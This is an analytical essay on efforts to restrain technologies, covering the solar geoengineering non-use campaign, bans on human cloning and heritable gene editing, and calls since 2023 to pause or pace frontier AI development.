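The proposal does not restrict atmospheric and climate research. It could allow exceptions for local methods, such as making surfaces more reflective. Governments could make the ban permanent or temporary.

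The agreement's effect on computer modelling of geoengineering is less clear. Modelling is arguably not "development of technologies", so public agencies could continue to fund it. But Biermann and colleagues hope that declarations of non-use will reduce the incentives for further research. They would identify restricted projects mainly by the purpose that scientists state in their funding proposals, or by the need for a public licence. A purpose test is easy to get around, because a team that wanted to know how particles spread in the stratosphere could apply for money to study ozone.

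The agreement would bind only the countries that signed it. Biermann and colleagues suggest that if the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries joined, a voting majority in international institutions would be within reach. They are right about the numbers, since the EU's 27 members and Africa's 54 countries make up 81 of the UN's 193 members, 16 short of a majority. However, the UN Environment Assembly, where governments have discussed the subject, normally works by consensus.

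Biermann and colleagues point to earlier bans, including the moratorium on mining in Antarctica and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. They argue that the weapons bans have not held back legitimate biology or chemistry. That is a good answer to fears that a non-use agreement would hold back climate science, but it does little to show that countries would comply. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining the biological weapons convention, though a fleet of aircraft cooling the planet would be much harder to hide.

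### Who supports it

By July 2024, 500 experts had signed the call for a non-use agreement and 2,000 civil society groups had endorsed it, according to Mongabay's *Don't even study it* (2024). By January 2026 more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed, and the campaign's website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, now lists more than 640. The list grew by about fifteen names a month in its first two and a half years and by about six a month in the next year and a half. The signatories are still the largest academic network that publicly opposes the technology, according to *Who opposes solar geoengineering* (Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

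Bruggink and her co-authors studied policy documents and public statements from governments, civil society and academics, and found eight reasons for opposition:

- the risks and uncertainties
- the failure to deal with the causes of climate change
- the danger of delaying emission cuts
- likely breaches of international law
- the strengthening of unjust power relations
- the difficulty of governing the technology
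- technological hubris
- the violation of the Earth's integrity

Governments tend to stress law, precaution and the effect on emission cuts. Civil society groups more often mention colonial history and injustice, while academics focus on governability and geopolitics. Two of the four researchers, Aarti Gupta and Frank Biermann, also helped write the 2022 proposal, so they were partly studying their own movement. Their list is a good guide to the reasons opponents give, but it can't show which reasons matter most.

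Davies (2026), in *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*, concluded that concern about the kind of society geoengineering might create or allow to continue explains the opposition better than fears about safety or governance. If so, better safety data or a well-designed treaty would persuade few opponents. Supporters of cooling also take the list seriously. Simmens (2026), in *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies*, shared it with fellow advocates and warned that they would stay on the defensive until they could answer it. He knew of no paper that had tried to do so systematically.

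### Governments and the United Nations

Governments had already agreed to a more limited restriction in 2010, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis and its risks had been properly considered. They made an exception for small studies in a controlled setting. Opponents of geoengineering call the decision a de facto moratorium, but it isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

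In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a UN Environment Assembly resolution asking for an assessment of geoengineering. Switzerland tried again in 2024 by proposing an expert group. African and Pacific countries wanted a commitment to non-use instead, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree. Garard (2024), who attended, concluded that there was no global consensus on the technology as a response to climate change.

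Pacific island states prevented a permissive resolution, for which the non-use campaign credits them, but the outcome added no new limit. Some of the countries keenest on limits helped to block a UN assessment in 2024, five years after some of the countries least willing to accept limits had blocked an earlier one. According to a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, published by United Nations University, there is still no comprehensive international framework for research or deployment.

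Africa's environment ministers have gone furthest. Their conference, which represents all 54 African countries, called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023 and renewed the call in 2025. Vanuatu's climate envoy has asked for one too. The European Parliament called for a non-use agreement in late 2023, according to *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* by DSG, an American group that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering. Germany's Federal Environment Agency backed the idea in 2024, which is less surprising because Dirk Messner of that agency co-wrote the original proposal.

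Few of these supporters could cool the planet themselves. Horton, Smith and Keith consider ten states technically capable of it. Of these, only France and Germany have any link to the calls for non-use, through the European Parliament and the German agency, and neither government has committed to non-use. A promise from a country that could never have deployed the technology does not directly reduce the number of actors that might.

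It could still matter indirectly, because much of the tropical and subtropical land where a large programme would need airbases is in Africa. If African governments refused to host the aircraft, a programme would be harder to run, although a country with its own tropical territory could manage without African bases. The five commitments don't mention hosting, so a commitment to refuse it would be a useful addition.

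### Bans in American states

The firmest legal limits have come from politicians with little connection to the scholars. In 2024, Tennessee banned releasing substances to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025, and offenders in Florida can face up to five years in prison and a fine of $100,000.

Many supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals secretly sprayed on the public. Biermann and colleagues object to something governments might do in future, whereas these campaigners think it is already happening. Their bills often also cover cloud seeding, an old method of encouraging rain or snow that is unrelated to cooling the planet.

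Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)*, reports that Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a proposed ban in March, calling it a response to a "non-existent problem". A conservative research institute in Texas also urged its state to reject any ban on weather modification. But Iowa's House of Representatives passed a bill against cloud seeding that month.

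A state ban can keep out a balloon launch or a university test, as the non-use scholars would want, but researchers can move to another state even more easily than to another country. The bans also make it easier to dismiss all opposition to solar geoengineering as conspiracy theory, although the scholars' arguments don't depend on conspiracy theories.

### The case for research

Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering?* (2023) describes how the 2022 call polarised climate researchers. Many who doubted that anyone could ever justify deployment still saw a strong case for research.

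In February 2023, more than 110 physical and biological scientists signed the *Letter of support for research on atmospheric aerosols* (Doherty, Rasch and colleagues, 2023). They shared Crutzen's concern about losing the cooling from air pollution, which offsets roughly a third of the warming from greenhouse gases. They expected governments to face a decision about geoengineering within one or two decades and wanted an international scientific assessment before then, based on modelling, observations and small field experiments with negligible environmental effects.

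The signatories considered the uncertainties too large to support using the technology, and asked for an assessment and cooperative international decisions first. They also opposed the sale of cooling credits, which is Make Sunsets' business. On these points they agree with much of the non-use campaign, even though they include David Keith and Frank Keutsch of SCoPEx.

Wieners (2023), in *open letter*, announced a second appeal the same week. The accompanying paper, *Solar Radiation Modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* (2023), warned that worsening climate damage could push governments into rash decisions, and called careful investigation safer than "wilful ignorance". A government facing a deadly heatwave, for example, might act before the research had been done.

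This is a strong argument if a desperate government might act whether or not it had good science. It is much weaker if research makes governments more willing to act or less willing to cut emissions. Geoengineering News summarises the little evidence there is on both effects. Gao, Sie and colleagues taught university students about the technology and found that their support for deployment fell, while moderate support for research continued. In experiments by Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, however, participants put less effort into cutting emissions when geoengineering was more effective. Neither study settles the question, because classrooms and laboratory games are very different from the settings in which governments make decisions.

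Supporters of research also argue that restraint would leave the field to less open actors. Funding patterns partly support this argument. Salata Institute (2024) found that governments and philanthropies had contributed roughly similar amounts, but governments tended to fund sceptical research and private donors more ambitious work. Ending public funding could therefore remove some of the most sceptical studies first. Foundations and universities could join the proposed non-use agreement voluntarily, but it would not bind a donor or investor who declined.

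Some environmentalists have adopted this view. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, announced in March 2026 that it supported structured research, because ignoring the subject could leave governments unprepared. The Climate Action Network, an international alliance of environmental groups, still opposes both deployment and outdoor experiments.

### What precaution requires

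Both sides say they are being cautious. In law, the precautionary principle holds that governments should not use scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat as an excuse to do nothing, but geoengineering and global warming are both threats of this kind. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries should take precautionary measures to reduce the harmful effects of climate change. *Geoengineering, the precautionary principle and the search for climate safety* (2025) points out that scientists originally proposed geoengineering as such a precaution.

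In a May 2026 working paper, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) tried to take a middle position on solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM). It concluded that current science "does not support SRM as a viable climate response", but also wrote that precaution "does not mean paralysis" and accepted limited research under globally coordinated oversight. De Richter (2026) reproduced the paper's findings for an online discussion group.

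Several specialists thought the headline finding went beyond the evidence. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, thinks the major assessments show that the evidence is too weak to justify deployment, not that the technology cannot work. He also fears that if the public hears that science has rejected the idea, African scientists will lose funding while work continues in richer countries. African experts evidently don't all support his ministers' call for non-use.

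The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign objected to the other half of UNEP's position. Its reply, *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), argued that research cannot solve problems that are not gaps in knowledge, such as who would control the temperature. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, led the reply and a longer academic version published in November.

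The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises the academic case against using solar geoengineering. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors argue that nobody could safely obtain this evidence for geoengineering, because a small test can't show what full-scale use would do to the climate, and a test large enough to show it would impose those risks itself. They conclude that precaution requires governments not to develop, test outdoors or deploy the technology. Ordinary climate research would stay unrestricted.

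Their argument is strong against the hope that a few balloon flights could prove global cooling safe, but weaker against small experiments with a narrower aim. Research can rule the technology out more easily than it can prove it safe. A bad result from SCoPEx, for example, could have counted against deployment without putting anyone at risk.

The main dispute is over whether to compare the dangers of geoengineering with those of warming. In its July reply, the campaign accepts that decision-makers must weigh the harms of both action and inaction. But it rejects this comparison because it sees warming as a reason to cut emissions, not to intervene in the climate a second time. This argument is persuasive as long as emission cuts can still prevent the worst harm. The November climate conference in Antalya ended without adopting its main decision, and its draft text acknowledged that warming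 would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. Gupta said the failure should make people more wary of using the overshoot to promote geoengineering, while supporters of research see it as a reason to study geoengineering.

The law does not settle the dispute either. The campaign cites recent advisory opinions from three international courts and relies most on one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which shifted the burden of proof in environmental cases. On that basis, developers would have to show that the technology was safe and governable. But advisory opinions are not binding. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICJ's caution regarding precaution* also notes that the International Court of Justice made only limited remarks on precaution in its 2025 climate opinion, although many states had wanted guidance on geoengineering.

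### Money and meetings since 2022

Britain, one of the capable states, is doing what the first two commitments would forbid. In 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, committed about £57 million to a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling, which includes small outdoor experiments. The campaign's Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement website lists a response by Raymond Pierrehumbert and the climatologist Michael Mann, who compared the programme to using aspirin for cancer. ARIA does publish what it funds, so critics can examine the projects.

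Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, is much less open. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In April it released a voluntary code of conduct. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) notes that experts still criticised the company for not disclosing what the particles are made of.

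Stardust plans to sell only to governments, so it would have no market if they all promised not to deploy solar geoengineering. Such a promise might therefore stop its investors, whereas a ban on public funding would not have. Every rich or powerful country that might buy would have to join, since a single large customer could be enough. Private demand looks much weaker. Make Sunsets, which sells to individuals and companies, had about 13 months of cash left by December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

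The October summit in Reykjavik, which drew more than 250 people, is the clearest sign that the subject has become respectable. Renaissance Philanthropy, a two-year-old American non-profit, organised it through a programme on climate emergencies. Heatmap called it a "coming out party", though a hesitant one held behind closed doors. Joshua Elliott, who runs the programme, attributed the new interest to the failure of climate policy and described Donald Trump's second election as a "nail in the coffin".

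If Elliott is right, the campaign was working against rising temperatures and failing politics as well as a few enthusiastic scientists. The field might have grown faster without the campaign, but nobody can measure that. Security arguments are adding to the pressure. The American Council for Capital Formation, a business-backed research group, argued in March that the United States should lead this research in case China gets ahead. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026) reports that an Indian government think tank set up a working group in May on the technology's risks and governance.

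### No deployment and no normalisation

The proposal aims to prevent both the deployment of geoengineering and its normalisation, the process by which it becomes an ordinary subject for research, investment and policy. The five commitments serve these aims to different degrees, and some have had more success than others.

| Commitment | Aim it mainly serves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
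| No public funding | No normalisation | Britain is paying for a large programme |
| No outdoor experiments | Both | Some US states have bans and Mexico has announced one, but Britain supports small tests |
| No patents | No normalisation | No international commitment |
| No deployment | No deployment | Nobody has cooled the planet, and Africa's ministers reject the idea |
| No support in international institutions | No normalisation | UNEP calls the technology unviable but accepts limited research |

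The campaign's stated purpose in 2022 was to prevent further normalisation, which it has so far failed to do. It has done better at organising political opposition to deployment. The absence of deployment is not yet evidence of success, because nobody was close to deploying in 2022 and the necessary aircraft still do not exist.

Governments might find it easier to agree not to use solar geoengineering if they left the question of what scientists may study for later. The scientists who signed the 2023 letter supporting research also opposed use under current conditions, and UNEP does not consider the technology ready. The agreement would be useful only if the United States and China joined, since Horton and his co-authors think only those two countries could keep a programme going against strong opposition.

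Non-use supporters have a serious reason to resist this bargain. If research continues for twenty years, it will produce the equipment for deployment, along with experts and companies that have an interest in ending the ban. Governments that promised not to deploy when it was impossible may not keep that promise once it becomes easy. The two sides also disagree about assessment. Supporters of research want an international assessment before anyone decides, while under the fifth commitment governments would oppose treating geoengineering as a policy option, even in IPCC assessments. A deal limited to deployment would have to leave that disagreement open and include a rule for what happens when an assessment is finished. Without that rule, each side could expect the other to treat the results as permission to change the terms.

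## Using criminal law and professional sanctions: human cloning and heritable gene editing

Many governments let scientists do at least some laboratory research on human embryos but forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically edited one. A deal covering only the deployment of solar geoengineering would create the same kind of rule. Limits on the use of embryos tightened after a Scottish laboratory cloned a sheep, and again after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of genetically edited twins.

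### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had put the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg without a nucleus, then transferred the resulting embryo to another ewe. It took 277 such eggs to produce one live lamb, Dolly.

The same method might work in people, and governments reacted quickly. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against it for signature in 1998. Japan passed a law in 2000 and Britain in 2001, each with prison terms of up to ten years. According to the English text from Japanese Law Translation, the Japanese act prohibits transferring cloned or human-animal hybrid embryos into a uterus, to prevent their birth. The US Congress never passed a ban, because members who agreed on banning cloned babies disagreed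 about whether to ban cloning embryos for research.

The same disagreement prevented a treaty. France and Germany proposed a UN convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to prohibit research cloning too. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, note that many of the countries that rejected the declaration already had scientists doing research it would have affected. Supporters of the wider ban held out for it and so lost a binding ban on reproductive cloning, which hardly any government opposed.

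Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced a child for testing. The fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said he had transferred cloned embryos to women but that no successful pregnancy had resulted. He offered no evidence that persuaded other scientists. Laboratory work continued, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2018 a Shanghai team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method.

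### The He Jiankui case

Heritable editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier after 2012. In December 2015, according to MIT Technology Review, the organisers of an international summit agreed that it would be "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children before anyone knew the procedure was safe.

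In November 2018, just before the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the father had HIV. The medical case was weak, since clinics could already wash a father's sperm to prevent him from passing on the virus.

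Scientists strongly condemned He Jiankui's experiment after the children were born, but they said too little beforehand. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter of condemnation, and his university dismissed him. Some American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had urged him to stop, but none had raised the alarm in public.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that he was convicted of practising medicine without a licence, under Article 336 of the criminal code. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did, but no criminal law specifically covered it, and a licensed fertility doctor might have been harder to convict.

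China closed this gap with an amendment that took effect in March 2021. It makes implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime in itself, with up to seven years in prison. The court had already convicted He Jiankui under the older rule, although BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls the amendment retrospective legislation that justified his jailing. He left prison in 2022 and has since returned to research, so he did not lose his standing completely.

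### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute; the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang; and Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 pause.

Leading CRISPR researchers asked each government to promise not to allow any pregnancies involving heritable gene editing for a fixed period. Five years "might be appropriate", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, judged the use justified and found broad agreement in its own society. Laboratory research and treatments that edit patients' non-reproductive cells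 could continue.

Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign, objecting that a moratorium might last indefinitely and would suppress open discussion. A co-leader of a World Health Organization committee on the subject rejected "a vague moratorium". In The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire reply that the proposal was temporary and quite specific, and call the worry about an indefinite moratorium something of a straw man. Their reply holds for the opening period, but the second stage depended on broad agreement in a society, which nobody has a good way to measure, so Doudna had some reason to worry about that stage.

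A reader of their essay asked what the word "moratorium" added, since expert reports had already set nearly the same conditions. Getz answered that those reports dealt with how to proceed, whereas the moratorium left open whether to proceed at all. A statement the summit's organisers made days after the twins were announced supports this reading. It condemned premature trials but also said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials.

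Kaan and colleagues object to moratoriums and early legislation. In their view, a moratorium would send researchers to the countries with the weakest rules, and a law would fix an ethical consensus that is still forming. They prefer non-binding norms that scientists would revise as the technology changes and that clinics, companies, universities, funders and journals would enforce.

But He Jiankui had ignored this kind of norm. Japan's experience also counts against relying on norms alone. Its guidelines prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos but set no penalty, and in December 2025 JST, the country's science and technology agency, reported an expert panel's conclusion that "legal regulation is necessary" to make them effective. Parliament passed the law on 17 July 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*, anyone who implants an edited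 embryo in a person or animal faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days, during which officials can order changes. These requirements burden honest researchers, though much less than a ban would.

Governments never jointly committed to the 2019 moratorium, and *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that there is still no comprehensive treaty on genome editing. National rules restrict much of what the moratorium would have. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

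### From the clinic to the journal

An edited embryo can become a child only if someone transfers it to a womb, so fertility clinics are the natural place to enforce a ban. In Britain a regulator licenses the clinics, and transferring an edited embryo is a crime. A clinic that did so would risk its whole business for one patient. That risk deters established doctors more than outsiders, who have no licence to lose.

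The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable embryo editing through a clause of about 100 words in the annual federal budget. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency treats an edited embryo as such a product. Since late 2015 the clause has barred the FDA from acknowledging any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. The application legally counts as never received, so the trial can't begin.

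The clause therefore applies without the FDA having to judge safety, and it also blocks techniques such as mitochondrial replacement, which swaps the small part of a mother's DNA that lies outside the nucleus. It expires unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft budget, and the full committee restored it within weeks. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, says the clause has "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should be permanent. He also sees scientists losing interest in that discussion.

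Patent owners also restrict heritable gene editing through their licences. The Broad Institute's written licences for base editing and prime editing, two newer methods that change DNA without cutting through both strands, forbid use on the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos). Universities and other non-profit institutions don't need a written licence for internal research, so the restriction mostly affects companies.

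Journals have less power. In 2015, Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou wrote the first paper on editing human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Nature* and *Science* rejected it, but a smaller journal published it, and within five years other teams had published more than ten papers on similar work. No journal published He Jiankui's account of the twins, but editors saw it too late to do more than deny him credit.

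### Start-ups and a ten-year call

On 27 May 2025, three organisations that represent scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025)). They argued that evidence of safety is lacking, that few cases need editing while other therapies are advancing, and that there is no global agreement on the ethics (International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), joint announcement, 2025). Many of their members develop those other therapies, and a scandal over edited babies could harm them. The organisations therefore have an interest in a moratorium, though this doesn't make their reasons wrong.

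The call for a moratorium has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes, and is meant to guide legislatures. The organisations repeated it that November, after news of commercial plans. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued for a moratorium again in August 2026.

By then several start-ups had entered the field. NPR (2025) reported in August 2025 on Cathy Tie's Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, the first to announce that it wanted to make gene-edited babies. The company closed in March 2026. On X, Tie blamed "co-founder conflict", while the press release for her next company, Origin Genomics, mentions Manhattan's "constructive conclusion". Origin promises to work only in the United States, under independent ethics review and within the law.

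*Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, by campaigners at the Center for Genetics and Society, says Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal limits. These laws give patients access to treatments that regulators have not approved, but usually only after a first round of human trials. The budget clause prevents those trials, so this route looks doubtful.

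Other companies have considered going abroad. The founder of Bootstrap Bio suggested that it might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Preventive, whose investors include Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of Nucleostream said that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. His estimate concerns feasibility, so it could be right even if, as the three organisations think, understanding the risks properly would take much more than a decade.

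South Africa may also be open to heritable gene editing. Its health department published guidelines in 2024 that Zou and colleagues find more encouraging than those elsewhere. Scholars disagree about whether an older South African law, which forbids manipulating embryos for reproductive cloning, also forbids editing them. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* argues that people in such disputes often read, or misread, legal texts in ways that serve a political position.

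### Law, safety and demand

The bans deserve only some of the credit for the absence of known cloned children. The United States has no federal criminal law against human cloning, yet nobody there is known to have produced a cloned child either. Hardly anyone needs a clone to treat or avoid a disease, and the losses in animal cloning would deter most doctors.

Heritable editing has a better medical case than cloning, but a couple can usually avoid passing on a disease by choosing among their own embryos. The clinic fertilises several eggs, tests the embryos and transfers a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child related to both parents when every embryo will inherit the disease. The table shows how unusual that is, assuming a couple has four embryos.

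| Parents' genes | Chance that each embryo inherits the disease | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|
| Two faulty copies cause the disease, and each parent has one | 25% | 0.4% |
| One faulty copy causes it, and one parent has one | 50% | 6% |
| Two faulty copies cause it, and each parent has two | 100% | 100% |
| One faulty copy causes it, and one parent has two | 100% | 100% |

Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year fall into the hopeless groups. A 2020 report by British and American academies put the number of such couples at up to 200 in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. Better medicine could raise these numbers a little. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients treated with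 gene editing can still pass on their mutations.

Safety is the other obstacle. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, which biologists call mosaicism, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If one cell in ten carries a harmful edit, a random sample of five cells would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Newer methods cause fewer errors, but ISCT lists a June 2026 news report headed "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others".

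Still, the limits have restrained some people. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness but, according to Zou and colleagues, has not done so because he lacks official approval. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the budget clause, and companies have discussed moving to Honduras or the Emirates, which suggests that American law matters to them. Weak demand and safety problems probably kept the number of willing people very small, so fairly modest laws could hold most of them back.

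That balance could change, because some investors are interested in non-medical demand. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that there was no real benefit in using editing against disease, and one of his slides read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Experts doubt that editing would work well for a trait such as intelligence, because many genes shape it, each with a small effect. Parents might pay to try anyway, and far more than a dozen a year want a cleverer child.

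### How erosion would show

Laboratory progress is a poor sign that these limits are eroding, because most of them allow it. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported alarm in June 2026 over the editing of single-cell embryos. The same month, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment on a gene that early embryos need. David Liu, one of its co-authors, had signed the 2019 call for a moratorium, but his participation was consistent with that call because it never covered such research.

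Changes to the rules on pregnancy would matter more. Congress could let the budget clause lapse or add an exception for a few severe diseases, or the Broad could rewrite its licences. Professional guidelines can change their wording before the rules change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", which some critics saw as a step towards allowing it. The 2019 proposal allowed for exceptions, so granting one isn't necessarily a failure, but it would be if a government did so without the evidence and public debate that were supposed to come first.

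The next unauthorised birth would also test the professional sanctions. If investors stayed, a respectable journal published the results and the scientists kept their posts, those sanctions would have failed, even where the criminal law remained in force.

Outsiders might not learn of another gene-edited baby for years. The world found out about the twins because the scientist who edited their embryos wanted recognition, and the threat of prison now gives anyone who repeats the experiment a strong reason to keep quiet. A lack of announcements is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been in 2018. Regulators can learn more by watching for the necessary preparations, such as a company hiring embryologists in a country with no rules on embryo editing or a clinic there advertising for couples.

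## Asking competitors to pause: frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Many companies want to build the best AI model, and investors and customers reward whoever does it first, whereas very few people want to make gene-edited babies. Restraint in AI therefore requires competitors to give up something valuable at the same time. Scientists, campaigners and company employees have asked for this since 2023. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly agreed that development should slow, but none halted it.

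### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table below gives invented payoffs for each outcome, with company A's first and company B's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking it. A government could solve it with any penalty for racing worth more than 1 point.

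But AI may be a different game. A company that thinks a race could end in disaster should put a lower value on winning one. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, A does best by slowing when B slows and racing when B races. A's choice then depends on how far it trusts B to slow. If the chance that B slows is *q*, slowing gives A an average of 3*q*, and racing gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so A should slow if *q* is more than one half.

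That level of trust is harder to reach with more competitors. If a single racing company can spoil the result, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all of them slow is 53% with six rivals and 48% with seven, so a company that would slow with six rivals should race with seven.

So people who disagree about whether a slowdown is possible may disagree about which game the companies are in. In the second game, reassurance can be enough. The security specialist John Strand told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. In the first game, that belief doesn't help, and somebody has to enforce the limit. Governments can enforce a limit on companies, but nobody can easily enforce one on the United States or China.

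### Five requests

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered an AI company, xAI, that same month. No leading laboratory announced a halt. In May Google said it was training a new model, Gemini.

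In October 2025 the institute organised a second, more drastic statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, though companies would have remained free to improve and sell less powerful systems. The prohibition would have lasted until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public buy-in is as hard to measure as the "broad agreement" in the 2019 proposal on gene editing.

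Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the subject of a pause on 4 June 2026 in a report on how much AI was already speeding up AI research. It wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), is stronger than this wording. Anthropic argued that a real pause would need several companies in several countries to stop together under rules everyone could verify. It expected this to be harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

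In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Signatories include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and now has 1,386.

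Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did ask for that on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
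3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The five requests include four kinds of restraint, which news reports often run together.

| Kind of restraint | Who asked for it | What would end it | How to tell whether it worked |
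|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Signatories of the 2023 letter | Time, after at least six months | Training of more powerful models stops |
| Prohibition | Signatories of the 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody builds superintelligence |
| Option to slow | Anthropic in June 2026 and the employees in July | Not applicable, since nothing has to stop | The tools exist and would work if needed |
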